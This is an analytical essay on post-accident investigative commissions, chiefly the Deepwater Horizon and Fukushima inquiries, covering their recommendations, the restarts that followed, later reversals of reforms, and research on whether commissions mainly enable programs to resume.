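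The co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida, and William Reilly, a Republican who had run the Environmental Protection Agency. The commission had no subpoena power. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, persuaded the companies to cooperate, and Chevron, a competitor of BP, tested the cement for the investigation.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in January 2011 that the blowout was preventable. Its recommendations volume lists nine decisions that raised the risk at the Macondo well when a safer alternative existed, seven of which saved time. BP chose not to wait for more of its preferred centralizers, the devices that keep the steel pipe centered in the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. Halliburton, the cement contractor, and perhaps BP did not wait for the results of a test of whether the cement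 would stay stable. BP skipped a further check on the finished cement. BP staff on the rig, and perhaps staff of the rig's owner, Transocean, did not investigate further when they got a worrying pressure reading that they could not explain.

Other oil companies blamed BP and said they would not have taken such risks, but the commission wrote that the root causes "are systemic" and might recur without significant reform of both industry practice and government policy, as quoted in Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was "Avoidable"* (2011). Reilly explained in the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011) that he had "reluctantly" concluded the problem was system-wide because Transocean and Halliburton, which had also failed, worked for oil companies in virtually every ocean.

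The mistakes two contractors made on BP's well are limited evidence about their work elsewhere. They may have worked more carefully for other customers, and the commission had investigated only one well in detail. Patrick Haggerty made a similar objection in 1979, when he refused to judge all nuclear plants from a review of one.

But the commission had better evidence for its conclusion than the contractors' records. No company had a ready means of stopping a blowout a mile under water. The industry had spent billions on reaching deep oil and essentially nothing on coping with a disaster there. Companies had also fought a rule requiring them to write safety management plans, and the regulator did not adopt it until September 2010. Between 1996 and 2009, Gulf operators reported 79 accidents in which they lost control of a well. All of this would count against the industry even if BP had been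 unusually careless.

The regulator was also to blame. The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, and inspected the rigs. Its budget for regulation and leasing stayed flat or fell over two decades while deepwater production boomed. The commission found that pressure for revenue and quick permits often outweighed safety.

### Recommendations with no launch to hold back

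Salazar had already announced that he would split the Minerals Management Service into three. The commission thought this was a significant improvement but not enough. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency inside the Interior Department. The president would appoint a technically qualified director for a term of five or six years, long enough to run past an election. Fees from oil companies would pay for regulation, so the agency would not rely on Congress for money each year.

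The commission also proposed that operators in the riskiest waters prepare a "safety case", as companies do in the North Sea. The operator must identify the hazards of a particular well and show the regulator how it will manage them, instead of only following general rules. The commission also wanted oil companies to set up their own safety institute to inspect one another, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. It said the institute had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying organisation.

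The list also included raising the limit on what companies must pay for spill damage far above the existing $75 million, and putting 80% of the Clean Water Act fines toward restoring the Gulf.

None of these recommendations was a condition for restarting drilling, because the government had already lifted the ban. The Stever panel had won extra tests after Challenger because NASA was still waiting to launch. The oil spill commission had no such leverage and could only try to persuade Congress. Its founding order dissolved it 60 days after its report.

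Graham and Reilly hoped that a rigorous account would begin to restore public confidence. They also wrote that the country could not realistically give up offshore oil. The report therefore supported continued drilling on safer terms, but it came too late to be the reason drilling resumed.

### The former commissioners grade the response

All seven commissioners tried to keep up the pressure after their panel closed by forming a private group, Oil Spill Commission Action. They volunteered their time, and the group ran on foundation money with one staff member. It had no legal powers, but it monitored whether the commission's recommendations were carried out. It interviewed officials and companies and published a report card around each anniversary.

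*Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* (Schrope, 2012) lists the grades from the first year, and gCaptain's *Panel Report Card* lists those from 2013.

| | April 2012 | April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The administration | B | B |
| The oil industry | C+ | B− |
| Congress | D | D+ |

Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2012) credits Interior with strengthening its rules on well design and separating leasing from safety. The department had replaced the old agency with two bureaus, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing and environmental review and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) for safety. Neither was as independent as the commission had asked, but its former members accepted that Interior had sound budgetary and practical reasons. The industry had founded a Center for Offshore Safety but placed it inside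 API. Congress had passed no law in response to the spill.

Congress got its slightly better mark in 2013 for passing the RESTORE Act, which sends 80% of the Clean Water Act fines to the Gulf. The commission had recommended that share, but the law lets states spend part of the money on economic development as well as the environment.

The second report card, Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013), concludes that offshore drilling had become "much safer" in three years. Its grades were rough, however. The group lowered the industry's grade in 2012 partly because of three spills around the world, and raised it in 2013 partly because there had been no major ones. A year without a big spill is weak evidence of safety, since even a careless industry has many such years. The containment equipment is better evidence, because nobody had any before April 2010 and companies had since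 built and tested it.

It is hard to say how much of this the commission caused. Salazar ordered the split in May 2010 and Interior issued its first new safety rules that autumn, both before the report. The House passed a bill in 2010 with many of the changes the commission later recommended, but the Senate did not act on it. The commission can claim more credit for the industry's safety center and the rule for dividing the fines, although others changed its design for both.

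### What later governments undid

The most important safety rule came out in April 2016, six years after the blowout. It set standards for blowout preventers, well design, cement and the monitoring of wells from shore. The rule drew on recommendations from several investigations of the disaster, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026). Graham and Reilly wrote that the rule might have prevented the accident if it had been in force in 2010.

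A year later President Donald Trump ordered a review of the rule. All seven former commissioners wrote to the interior secretary to defend it, but BSEE issued a looser version in May 2019, after reportedly granting 1,700 waivers from the original. The Biden administration tightened some requirements in 2023, and in February 2026 BSEE proposed relaxing the rule again. Operators would get 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, and they would have to send BSEE the qualifications of the outside experts who certify their equipment only if it asked.

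The dispute over testing blowout preventers shows why outsiders find it hard to tell whether a rule change is a correction or a weakening. The 2016 rule required companies to test the devices every two weeks, and the 2019 version let them apply to test every 21 days instead. Industry studies had found that frequent tests wear out the equipment. Erik Milito, the president of the National Ocean Industries Association, told Richards (2020), in *'We are much less safe.' 4 lessons from Deepwater Horizon*, that the requirement was still there and that "rollback" was the wrong word. That may be a fair defence of the testing interval, but it does not cover the other changes listed in The Conversation's *A decade after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, offshore drilling is still unsafe* (2020), such as dropping the requirement for continuous monitoring from shore.

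By the tenth anniversary, all seven former commissioners thought the country was only marginally better prepared than on the night of the explosion, according to a New York Times report excerpted in History News Network's *Ten Years After Deepwater Horizon, U.S. Is Still Vulnerable to Catastrophic Spills* (2020). That judgment fits poorly with their 2013 verdict of "much safer". They were now campaigning against the rule changes, and may have given too little credit to the containment equipment, which still existed.

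Interior undid the organisational reform on 10 July 2026, when Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that the safety reforms remain in force as regulations. A separate office still collects the revenue, so the merger does not fully recreate the old agency.

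The order also states that reviews of the disaster had traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, not to the way the regulator was organised. That account is selective, since the commission blamed the companies for the immediate mistakes but also found that mixing leasing with safety had weakened the regulator. Five months before the order, BSEE had proposed loosening one of the regulations the order relies on.

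Donald Boesch, a former commissioner, called the merger "worrisome" in a New York Times article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining* (2026). Two days before Burgum signed, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Some other lawmakers had barely noticed the plan, and Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, the state closest to the spill, said in April that he had not heard of it (E&E News, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, 2026).

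In 2011 the commission asked Congress to make the new structure permanent by law. Congress never did, so a later interior secretary could reunite the bureaus by order, just as an earlier one had separated them.

### Japan's parliament appoints its own commission

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people left their homes.

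The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), investigated itself, a private foundation ran its own study, and the cabinet appointed a committee led by Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor. But the conduct of the prime minister and his ministers during the crisis was in dispute, and the cabinet's own committee was poorly placed to judge it. In the autumn of 2011 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law creating the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), the first such body in the Diet's history.

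The Diet appointed ten members in December and gave them about six months. The chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission could demand documents, and if someone refused, it could ask a joint committee of the two houses to use parliament's investigative powers. It held nearly all its hearings in public and streamed them online. It questioned Naoto Kan, who had been prime minister during the accident, interviewed 1,167 people in all, and surveyed more than 10,000 evacuees.

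NAIIC published its report on 5 July 2012. Kurokawa's preface called the accident a "manmade disaster" that people "could and should have" foreseen and prevented, whereas TEPCO had presented the tsunami as a natural event too large for anyone to have expected. TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all the plant's electricity, but the regulator left the response to TEPCO, which did little.

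The report explained this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its staff knew less about reactors than the utilities did, and they let the utilities shape and delay new rules. Both had reason to avoid strict standards, because admitting that older plants needed improvement might have led to lawsuits and shutdowns.

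In the preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the Financial Times that blaming a national culture excuses the people who made the decisions. Curtis was right about the preface, which also fits badly with the rest of the report. Kemeny's commission found a regulator too close to its industry in the United States in 1979, and the oil spill commission found the same problem at another regulator in 2011. The evidence on ministries, staffing and rules explains the failure without reference to national character.

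### The restart at Ohi

Japan had 54 commercial reactors before the Fukushima accident. Each had to shut for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders would not agree to restarts. No law imposed a general moratorium, but by 5 May 2012 every reactor had stopped.

Kansai Electric, which supplies the region around Osaka, warned of a serious power shortage that summer. The government had asked utilities to run computer "stress tests" of how their plants would cope with larger earthquakes and tsunamis. In April, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda and three of his ministers approved provisional safety standards, and soon judged that two reactors at Kansai Electric's Ohi plant met them. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which NAIIC was about to describe as captured by the industry it regulated, had checked the test results.

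The governor of Fukui, the prefecture where Ohi stands, had still not consented. Japanese law gives governors no veto over reactors, but utilities have agreements with local authorities and by custom do not restart a plant without their consent. The governor wanted Noda to tell the nation that the restart was necessary, and Noda did so on television on 8 June. The governor and the mayor of Ohi then agreed, and on 16 June Noda approved the restart. Large crowds protested outside the prime minister's office.

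Ohi's third reactor started up on 1 July and began supplying electricity on 5 July, the day NAIIC reported. The fourth followed later that month. Hatamura's committee did not finish until 23 July.

So the Ohi restart depended on a forecast of power cuts, a prime minister willing to take responsibility and the consent of a governor and a mayor, not on either state inquiry. NAIIC's report did not address the decision directly, because the future of nuclear power was outside its scope. But it undercut the basis for the restart by showing that the agency behind the safety checks had often given way to the industry. The reactors kept running until their next inspections in September 2013.

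### Seven recommendations and a regulator already on its way

NAIIC made seven recommendations and asked the Diet to plan and monitor their implementation.

| NAIIC's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| A permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator | The lower house set up a special committee in 2013 |
| Clearer responsibilities in an emergency | New emergency guidelines, with planning zones extended to about 30 km |
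| State responsibility for residents' health and welfare | Decontamination and long-term health surveys, some of which had already begun |
| Closer supervision of TEPCO and other operators | The state took control of TEPCO; utilities founded a safety institute modelled on the American one |
| An independent, open and expert regulator | The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 |
| New nuclear laws, with current standards applied to old plants | The Diet had amended the main reactor law in June 2012; new standards took effect in July 2013 |
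| Further independent commissions on unresolved questions, such as decommissioning | The Diet appointed none |

The table overstates NAIIC's influence. The Diet passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority on 20 June 2012, 15 days before NAIIC's report. The government had first proposed an agency under the environment ministry, but the opposition parties pushed for a commission that would make its own decisions. NAIIC's public hearings may have helped them. In February the head of the government's nuclear safety panel had admitted to NAIIC that Japan's safety guidelines were flawed. But the law also had other causes, above all the meltdown of three reactors and the loss of almost all public trust in the existing regulator.

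The prime minister appoints the new authority's five commissioners with the Diet's approval. The authority is attached to the environment ministry instead of the economy ministry, and ministers cannot direct its safety decisions. Many of its first staff came from the old agency. Its standards require utilities to plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and for severe accidents, at both existing and new reactors. A utility must prove that a reactor complies before restarting it.

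Restarts had to wait for this condition, which took years to meet. After the Ohi reactors stopped, Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years, until Kyushu Electric restarted a reactor at Sendai in August 2015. In 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because the utility could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The old agency had never turned down a reactor in that way, and the refusal is better evidence of the authority's independence than its founding law.

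Courts stopped plants that the authority had approved. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu ordered Kansai Electric to halt two reactors at Takahama, one of which was running, after residents of a neighbouring prefecture sued. A higher court lifted the order a year later. Other judges barred the Ikata plant, on the island of Shikoku, from operating and later allowed it to run.

The need for local consent delayed the restart of the largest plant, TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the coast north-west of Tokyo. Two of its reactors passed the main safety review in 2017. The authority then barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures, and the governor of Niigata did not agree to a restart until November 2025. TEPCO restarted reactor 6 in January 2026, the company's first restart since the disaster.

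That brought the number of reactors back in service to 15, out of 33 that remain usable. Fewer than 15 generate power at any one time, because some are always shut for inspection. Utilities permanently closed most of the others, often because an old reactor was not worth the cost of meeting the new standards.

The authority has also lost some of its power. The 2012 law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. In 2023 the government moved the limit into a law administered by the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power and now decides how long reactors may run. The change also let utilities exclude years that a reactor had spent shut down for reviews or court orders. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the authority's part in the change. The authority still checks the safety of ageing reactors.

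## Resumption or reform: what the record and the research show

After each of the five accidents, from Three Mile Island to Fukushima, the halted activity resumed, but the commissions' advice on organisation was adopted less consistently. Some critics conclude that accident commissions mainly help officials restart programs, whatever the commissioners intend, and that lasting reform is a rare by-product.

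| Accident and chair | Who appointed the commission | Months to report | Months to resumption | Were its recommendations restart conditions? | Who checked them | Main organisational reform about ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 (Kemeny) | President | 7 | 11 (low-power licence); 17 (full power) | Partly: a review before each new licence | The NRC itself | 1989: no single administrator, but a stronger chairman; no permanent outside overseer |
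| Challenger, 1986 (Rogers) | President | 4 | 32 | Only for the booster joint and other critical parts | NASA, with outside panels on the joint and critical parts | 1996: safety office open, but without control of safety staff at the field centres |
| Columbia, 2003 (Gehman) | Head of NASA | 7 | 30 | Yes, for 15 of 29 | A task group that NASA's head chose | 2013: technical authority at work, but run through the field centres |
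| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (Graham and Reilly) | President | 9 | 6 (end of ban); 10 (first permit) | No | No official body; the former commissioners did it privately | 2020: separate bureaus for leasing and safety, with no law to protect the split |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Kurokawa) | Japan's parliament | 16 | 16 (Ohi); 53 (first reactor under new standards) | No | Parliament, through a committee set up in 2013 | 2021: independent regulator at work, under a law older than the report |

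Months are counted from the day of the accident and rounded to the nearest whole month. The reporting date is the day the commission delivered or published its main report, excluding appendices and later dissents. For the Columbia board, that was 26 August 2003.

Resumption is harder to date because officials often lift a halt in stages. After Three Mile Island, regulators stopped licensing new reactors, so the two figures mark the licences for Sequoyah and North Anna. For the Gulf of Mexico, they mark the end of the drilling ban and the first permit for the kind of well the ban had covered. For Japan, they mark the start-up of a reactor at Ohi and, three years later, one at Sendai.

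Choosing the "main" organisational reform takes some judgement. For Challenger, the table tracks the safety office rather than the transfer of the shuttle program to headquarters, which NASA had reversed by 1996.

A commission's list of restart conditions does not seem to determine how long a program stays grounded. The Columbia board wrote 15 conditions and the Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, wrote almost none, yet the groundings lasted 30 and 32 months respectively.

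### The critics' claim in four premises

The claim that commissions mainly enable resumption depends on a chain of four premises:

1. A commission replaces the open question of whether a program should exist with a list of repairs.
2. The list makes the public more willing to accept the program.
3. This acceptance is what allows the program to restart.
4. Advice about organisation fades once the program is running again.

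Each of these needs its own evidence, because a commission could narrow a debate without reassuring anybody, or reassure the public when public opinion had no effect on the restart.

### Who narrows the question

The political scientist Kenneth Kitts thinks the narrowing starts with the president. His book, subtitled *The Politics of Damage Control*, covers five US national security panels, from the inquiry into the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor to the 9/11 Commission. According to Holland's review, *Commission the Truth*, Kitts concludes that presidents who appoint such panels tend to care more about protecting their own interests than about finding the facts. At the very least, a panel gives a president time and sets one of the terms of the debate.

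The choice of members matters most in this account. The Pearl Harbor panel consisted of four military men and a Supreme Court justice, and one of the generals was a friend of the secretary of war. In 1986 Reagan appointed the Tower Commission to examine his administration's secret sale of arms to Iran. The commission portrayed him as a confused president whose aides were out of control. A congressional committee and an independent counsel found that he had actively presided over an illegal policy. Holland objects that Congress has political interests too, so its harsher verdict is not necessarily more accurate.

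The sociologist Brian Wynne attributed the narrowing to the inquiry's procedure. His *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) examines the 1977 planning inquiry into a proposed plant for reprocessing used reactor fuel at Windscale in north-west England. A judge heard evidence for 100 days and recommended approval. Many objectors doubted whether the nuclear industry deserved trust and whether the country should commit itself to this kind of technology. Wynne argued that the inquiry worked as a ritual. The judge treated these doubts as disputes of fact that evidence could settle, which made a political commitment look like the result of neutral reasoning. Wynne's argument does not require anyone to act in bad faith, whereas Kitts's depends on the president's motives.

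Stephen Hilgartner's *Overflow and Containment in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2007) describes how disasters open technical systems to public questioning. In ordinary times, most people leave a levee or a reactor to its engineers. When it fails, questions spread beyond engineering to who paid for it, who had to live beside it and whether anyone should have built it. Officials and investigators then try to contain these questions within an agreed account of causes and remedies, so that people can trust the system again.

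A less suspicious explanation is that commissioners want somebody to act on their advice. *Policy learning and the public inquiry* (Stark, 2019) compares four inquiries, which examined the 2003 SARS outbreak in Canada, the 2007 floods in Britain, the 2009 bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria, and the earthquakes around Christchurch in New Zealand. It draws on 100 interviews with people who had run the inquiries, carried out their recommendations or watched from outside.

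Most of the inquiry staff Stark interviewed thought practical recommendations were harder to shelve because they threatened nobody. Roger Hargreaves, secretary of the British floods review, said his team had asked itself "how do we make it impossible for them to say no?" The team published the cost of its recommendations and a guide to carrying them out. A former National Farmers Union official said that if the review had blamed climate change, farmers would have argued about that and missed the practical advice.

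Four of the five accident commissions fit the premise, since none of them examined whether the activity should continue.

The Columbia board is the exception. It wrote that the country should replace the shuttle as soon as possible, and within five months President Bush announced the shuttle's retirement. The operator itself appointed this board, yet the board came closest to recommending an end to the program, which is not what Kitts's emphasis on who appoints a panel would lead us to expect. But Bush kept the shuttle flying until it had finished the space station, so even this board's wider view was compatible with a restart.

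A government can also ask a panel whether to continue a program at all. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima meltdowns, German Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed an ethics commission on the country's energy supply, and she ordered the oldest reactors to shut down before it met. In May the commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and the last three German reactors closed in April 2023. This suggests that a panel can help a government leave a program as well as resume one, and that the task it is given often reflects which of the two the government already prefers.

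A commission that asks a broader question can have less effect on policy. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission on the riots in American cities, under Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois. It blamed white society for creating and maintaining the ghetto, and its report sold more than two million copies. Tama, a political scientist who generally thinks well of commissions, writes in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) that it produced no significant changes in policy.

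### Experiments on public acceptance

Of the four premises, the idea that a commission makes the public more accepting is the easiest to test by experiment, and experiments have given it little support. For *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, Miller and Reeves (2017) ran four survey experiments to test whether Americans like a president's policy better when a commission backs it. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

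The two researchers describe one of these experiments in The Conversation's *Biden's Supreme Court commission probably won't sway public opinion*. Everyone read about a policy of encouraging police departments to use independent investigators when officers kill civilians. Four randomly chosen groups got different accounts of its origin:

- The federal government had issued the policy.
- President Obama had issued it.
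- Obama had announced it on the recommendation of a task force on policing.
- Obama's policy had come from the task force, whose co-chairs had relevant expertise.

People who read about the task force were no more likely to approve of Obama's handling of relations between police and communities than those who read that he had acted alone. They also had about the same confidence that police departments or independent investigators could review a killing fairly. Miller and Reeves found no significant difference in approval whether the president used a commission to write a policy or to carry it out.

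Miller and Reeves point out that all four experiments concerned Obama, and that a more prominent issue might give a different result. A larger limitation for accident commissions is that participants had not just watched a disaster, and they were given only a sentence about a task force rather than months of televised hearings. The experiments do show that mentioning outside experts is not enough to raise support.

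Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *If They Get It Right* (2006) comes closer to the situation after an accident. In two online experiments, 474 UK citizens read a newspaper-style story about an arthritis drug that regulators had approved and then withdrawn too late. The drug was fictional but based on Opren, which was withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths.

In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. They blamed the minister almost exactly as much as the other half did, with no sign that the appointment shielded the minister.

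In the second experiment, participants read an evaluation that either cleared the health department or criticised it. They were told that it came from either a judge's inquiry or a politician's speech, but the wording was otherwise the same. Critical evaluations raised the blame participants assigned from 6.97 to 7.69 on a ten-point scale, and the source made no significant difference. Participants also rated how unbiased the evaluation seemed, with ten as the most credible.

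| Source of the evaluation | Cleared the department | Criticised the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

People trusted the judge more than the politicians only when the judge found fault with the government. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility" and sees the same pattern in Lord Hutton's 2003 inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert. Commentators praised Hutton's independence until his report largely cleared the government, and then many ridiculed him. The report hardly changed voting intentions or opinions of Prime Minister Tony Blair.

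The drug story was only one case, and readers already found the critical version more accurate, at 6.92 out of ten against 5.43. A story in which the government seemed innocent might have reversed the result. The sample was also unrepresentative, though the significant results held with or without Sulitzeanu-Kenan's reweighting by gender and voting intention.

If the pattern is general, it is hard to calm the public with a commission, because many people will see a reassuring report as a whitewash, and a critical one is believable but increases blame. To help a restart, a commission has to be harsh enough for people to trust it, and that trust then has to extend to the repaired program. Sulitzeanu-Kenan did not test whether it does, and Three Mile Island is a discouraging example. Local approval of the government's handling of the accident fell by more than half in the year when the Kemeny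 and Rogovin reports came out.

*Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) found that appointing an inquiry did not make an issue drop out of the news faster, which British critics call kicking it into the long grass. The study followed media coverage of 40 events in the UK between 1984 and 2003, and coverage faded in the same way with or without an inquiry. Kitts may be right that panels give presidents time, but a commission probably does little to help a restart by taking the issue out of the news, since coverage fades anyway.

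Britons still demand inquiries. Flinders (2024) wrote in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* that more were running at once than ever before. Conditional credibility may help explain this demand, since people who want an inquiry can expect it to agree with them until it reports.

### Who had to agree to the restart

A lack of public acceptance can delay a restart only if it matters to somebody with the power to refuse. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had that power, and it resumed licensing even though most Americans had favoured a halt to construction and its reputation around Harrisburg was collapsing.

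NASA and the White House had the authority to fly the shuttle again, and the interior secretary had the authority to reopen the Gulf. None of them had to wait for public confidence to recover.

Japan is different, because a governor who answers to local voters can in practice hold up a restart, as the governor of Niigata did at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa until November 2025. That delay is the best evidence for the premise that public acceptance permits a restart. But the parliamentary commission had reported 13 years earlier, and its report had not secured local consent.

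Jordan Tama, who assembled the most systematic evidence on American commissions, argues that a commission may matter more to officials and lawmakers than to the general public. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011), a chapter of his book on the subject, analyses all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. His later data set, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama, 2013), runs to January 2009. He also conducted more than 200 interviews with policymakers and commission participants, according to the publisher's description of *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (Tama, 2011).

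Tama expected commissions to have more influence when they followed a crisis, were appointed by the executive branch and had a narrow mandate. He reports that a surprisingly large number led to important reforms, and that more than two-thirds issued unanimous reports. With a few exceptions, panels created by Congress had less influence than presidential ones, partly because Congress took so long to appoint members that the chance for reform could pass. The Japanese parliament's inquiry fits this explanation, since its members took office nine months after the accident and reported too late to shape the law on the new regulator.

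In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama explains that a commission's report can bring about reform by acting as a "focal point". After a crisis, many officials want change but cannot agree on what to change. A report with support from both parties gives them one proposal to unite behind. In January 2001 a commission on national security warned of a direct attack on American soil and got almost no attention. After 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman wrote a bill based on its main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

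One of Tama's examples suggests that a commission can help end a mission rather than restart it. In 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at a barracks in Beirut. A commission under Robert Long, a retired admiral, sharply criticised US policy in Lebanon, and Tama thinks this hastened Reagan's decision to withdraw the troops.

Tama's work therefore supports a different claim, that commissions help officials agree. Agreement can produce a reform, a withdrawal or a restart, depending on what officials already wanted. Critics mainly complain that commissions list repairs but leave out the largest question. That may be damage control, but Tama's expectation about narrow mandates suggests that such a list may also be the only one enough people will sign.

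Tama's data do not cover accident boards as a class, and he says national security reforms are easier to pass because they seldom affect most Americans directly. His measure also counts a reform as influence once it is adopted, whether or not it lasts, so it would count NASA's 1986 safety office as a success.

### What happens to organisational advice

Many scholars think most of a commission's advice fails, whether or not the program restarts. In *September 11 and postcrisis investigation* (2008), Charles Parker and Sander Dekker write that some reports set off substantive changes but that "the dustbin" appears to be the norm. One reason may be the number of recommendations. In Britain, 54 inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, an average of 59 each, according to Institute for Government figures in Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*. Many of them fell on organisations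 already short of staff and money. A House of Lords committee called the frequent failure to carry out recommendations the government had accepted "inexcusable", according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries under scrutiny*.

Stark thinks this reputation rests on weak evidence. Researchers had mostly relied on secondary sources and single cases, and few had interviewed the people involved. He chose his four inquiries partly because a similar emergency followed each one, which let him examine whether the reforms worked.

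On the whole, the people he interviewed thought they did. The British floods review led to a Flood Forecasting Centre, which brought river experts and weather forecasters together. In the storms of 2013–14 it warned officials of a dangerous surge before the storm had formed over the Atlantic. About 11,000 properties flooded, but nobody died. After the Australian inquiry, Victoria improved its fire warnings and created a single commissioner to coordinate the emergency services. In 2015 a fire destroyed 116 houses around Wye River, but the authorities had moved everyone out in time. In New Zealand, inspectors used a new system to check buildings after the 2016 earthquake.

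Several of these reforms were organisational, and they lasted long enough to be tested in practice and worked. But most of Stark's witnesses had run the inquiries or carried out the reforms, so they had reason to speak well of them. He tried to correct for this by checking documents and interviewing independent experts. He could not show how many people would have died under the old arrangements.

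The four inquiries also differ from accident commissions in that they examined how governments respond to floods, fires, earthquakes and disease, where no operator is waiting to resume work. A better flood warning does not delay a launch or take away a company's permit, so officials have less reason to weaken this kind of reform than to weaken an inspector who can halt operations.

Stark found much less change in the values behind policy. The two exceptions were a more precautionary approach to epidemics in Canada and a new rule in Victoria that protecting life comes before other goals. The Kemeny Commission thought changing attitudes mattered most, but Stark's results suggest that inquiries seldom change them, partly because their staff stop trying once they see what officials will accept.

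Some of the accident commissions' organisational advice had already failed before the restart. Carter rejected a single administrator for the NRC before licensing resumed, and NASA's safety office never gained control of the field centres' staff, even while the shuttle was grounded. Tama's theory suggests why some advice was accepted and some was not. Reforms inspired by commissions often centralise power, which makes them useful to presidents who want more control over their agencies. Carter strengthened the NRC's chairman, whom the president chooses, and declined to create a permanent outside overseer.

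Other reforms lasted for years and were then reversed under pressures that had little to do with the restart. NASA returned the shuttle program to Houston more than seven years after flights resumed, when budgets were shrinking. The Interior Department kept leasing and safety in separate bureaus for about 15 years, through several changes of government.

A reform's legal and financial basis predicts its survival better than the date of the restart. The NRC chairman's powers came from a reorganisation plan that went through Congress, and they remained in force decades later. Japan's regulator has its own law. The nuclear industry pays for its own institute, so no agency could close it to save money. By contrast, the structure of the Gulf bureaus, NASA's headquarters office and Carter's advisory committee all depended on executive decisions that a later executive could reverse.

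Reforms written into law can also be undone, as the weakening of Japan's regulator in 2023 showed. But the Japanese government had to bring a bill to parliament, in public view, whereas NASA cut its shuttle inspections in the 1990s without a legislative vote.

Even a well-designed reform needs somebody to defend it after the commission dissolves. Victoria appointed an implementation monitor, who reported publicly on how the state had handled later fires. Of the five accident commissions, only the Columbia board had a full-time body to check its restart conditions, and that body disbanded soon after the first launch.

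### What five cases cannot settle

With five cases, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. The countries, technologies and laws differ, and the two shuttle accidents involved the same agency, so they are hardly independent. The idea that statutes protect reforms better than executive orders fits all five, but it came from these cases and needs testing on others.

All five activities also restarted, and testing whether commissions make restarts more likely would require some programs that never came back. Governments may seldom appoint accident commissions for such programs, since officials who have already decided to close something have less need of a panel to explain how to repair it. Nuclear power, the shuttle and Gulf oil all had powerful supporters, large investments and no quick replacement, so they would probably have resumed without a commission.

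The decision to appoint a panel is political. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) compares British crises that led to inquiries with a random sample drawn from 620 issues that did not. It finds that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced whether an inquiry was appointed. A simple comparison of accidents with and without commissions would therefore mix the effects of the commission with those of the publicity and political trouble that led to it.

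Better records would help. Britain holds inquiries often, yet the Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) had to urge the government's Inquiry Unit to collect data on them, including their costs, in a standard format.

The Apollo 1 fire of 27 January 1967, which NASA investigated itself, offers a rough idea of how the shuttle program might have recovered from the 1986 Challenger accident without the Rogers Commission. NASA's board reported that April, and astronauts flew again on 11 October 1968, 20 months after the fire. An independent commission was therefore not necessary for a restart, and the wait was 10 to 12 months shorter than after either shuttle accident.

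Outside scrutiny may explain part of that difference, since the extra tests that the Stever panel demanded after Challenger helped delay the launch. But in 1967 NASA was also racing to meet President Kennedy's goal of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade, and it was already developing an improved version of the spacecraft. The White House also trusted NASA to investigate itself in 1967, but not in 1986.

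Apollo 1 also produced a lasting reform. After the fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still existed in the 1990s. It warned NASA against complacency then, but NASA did not take its advice.

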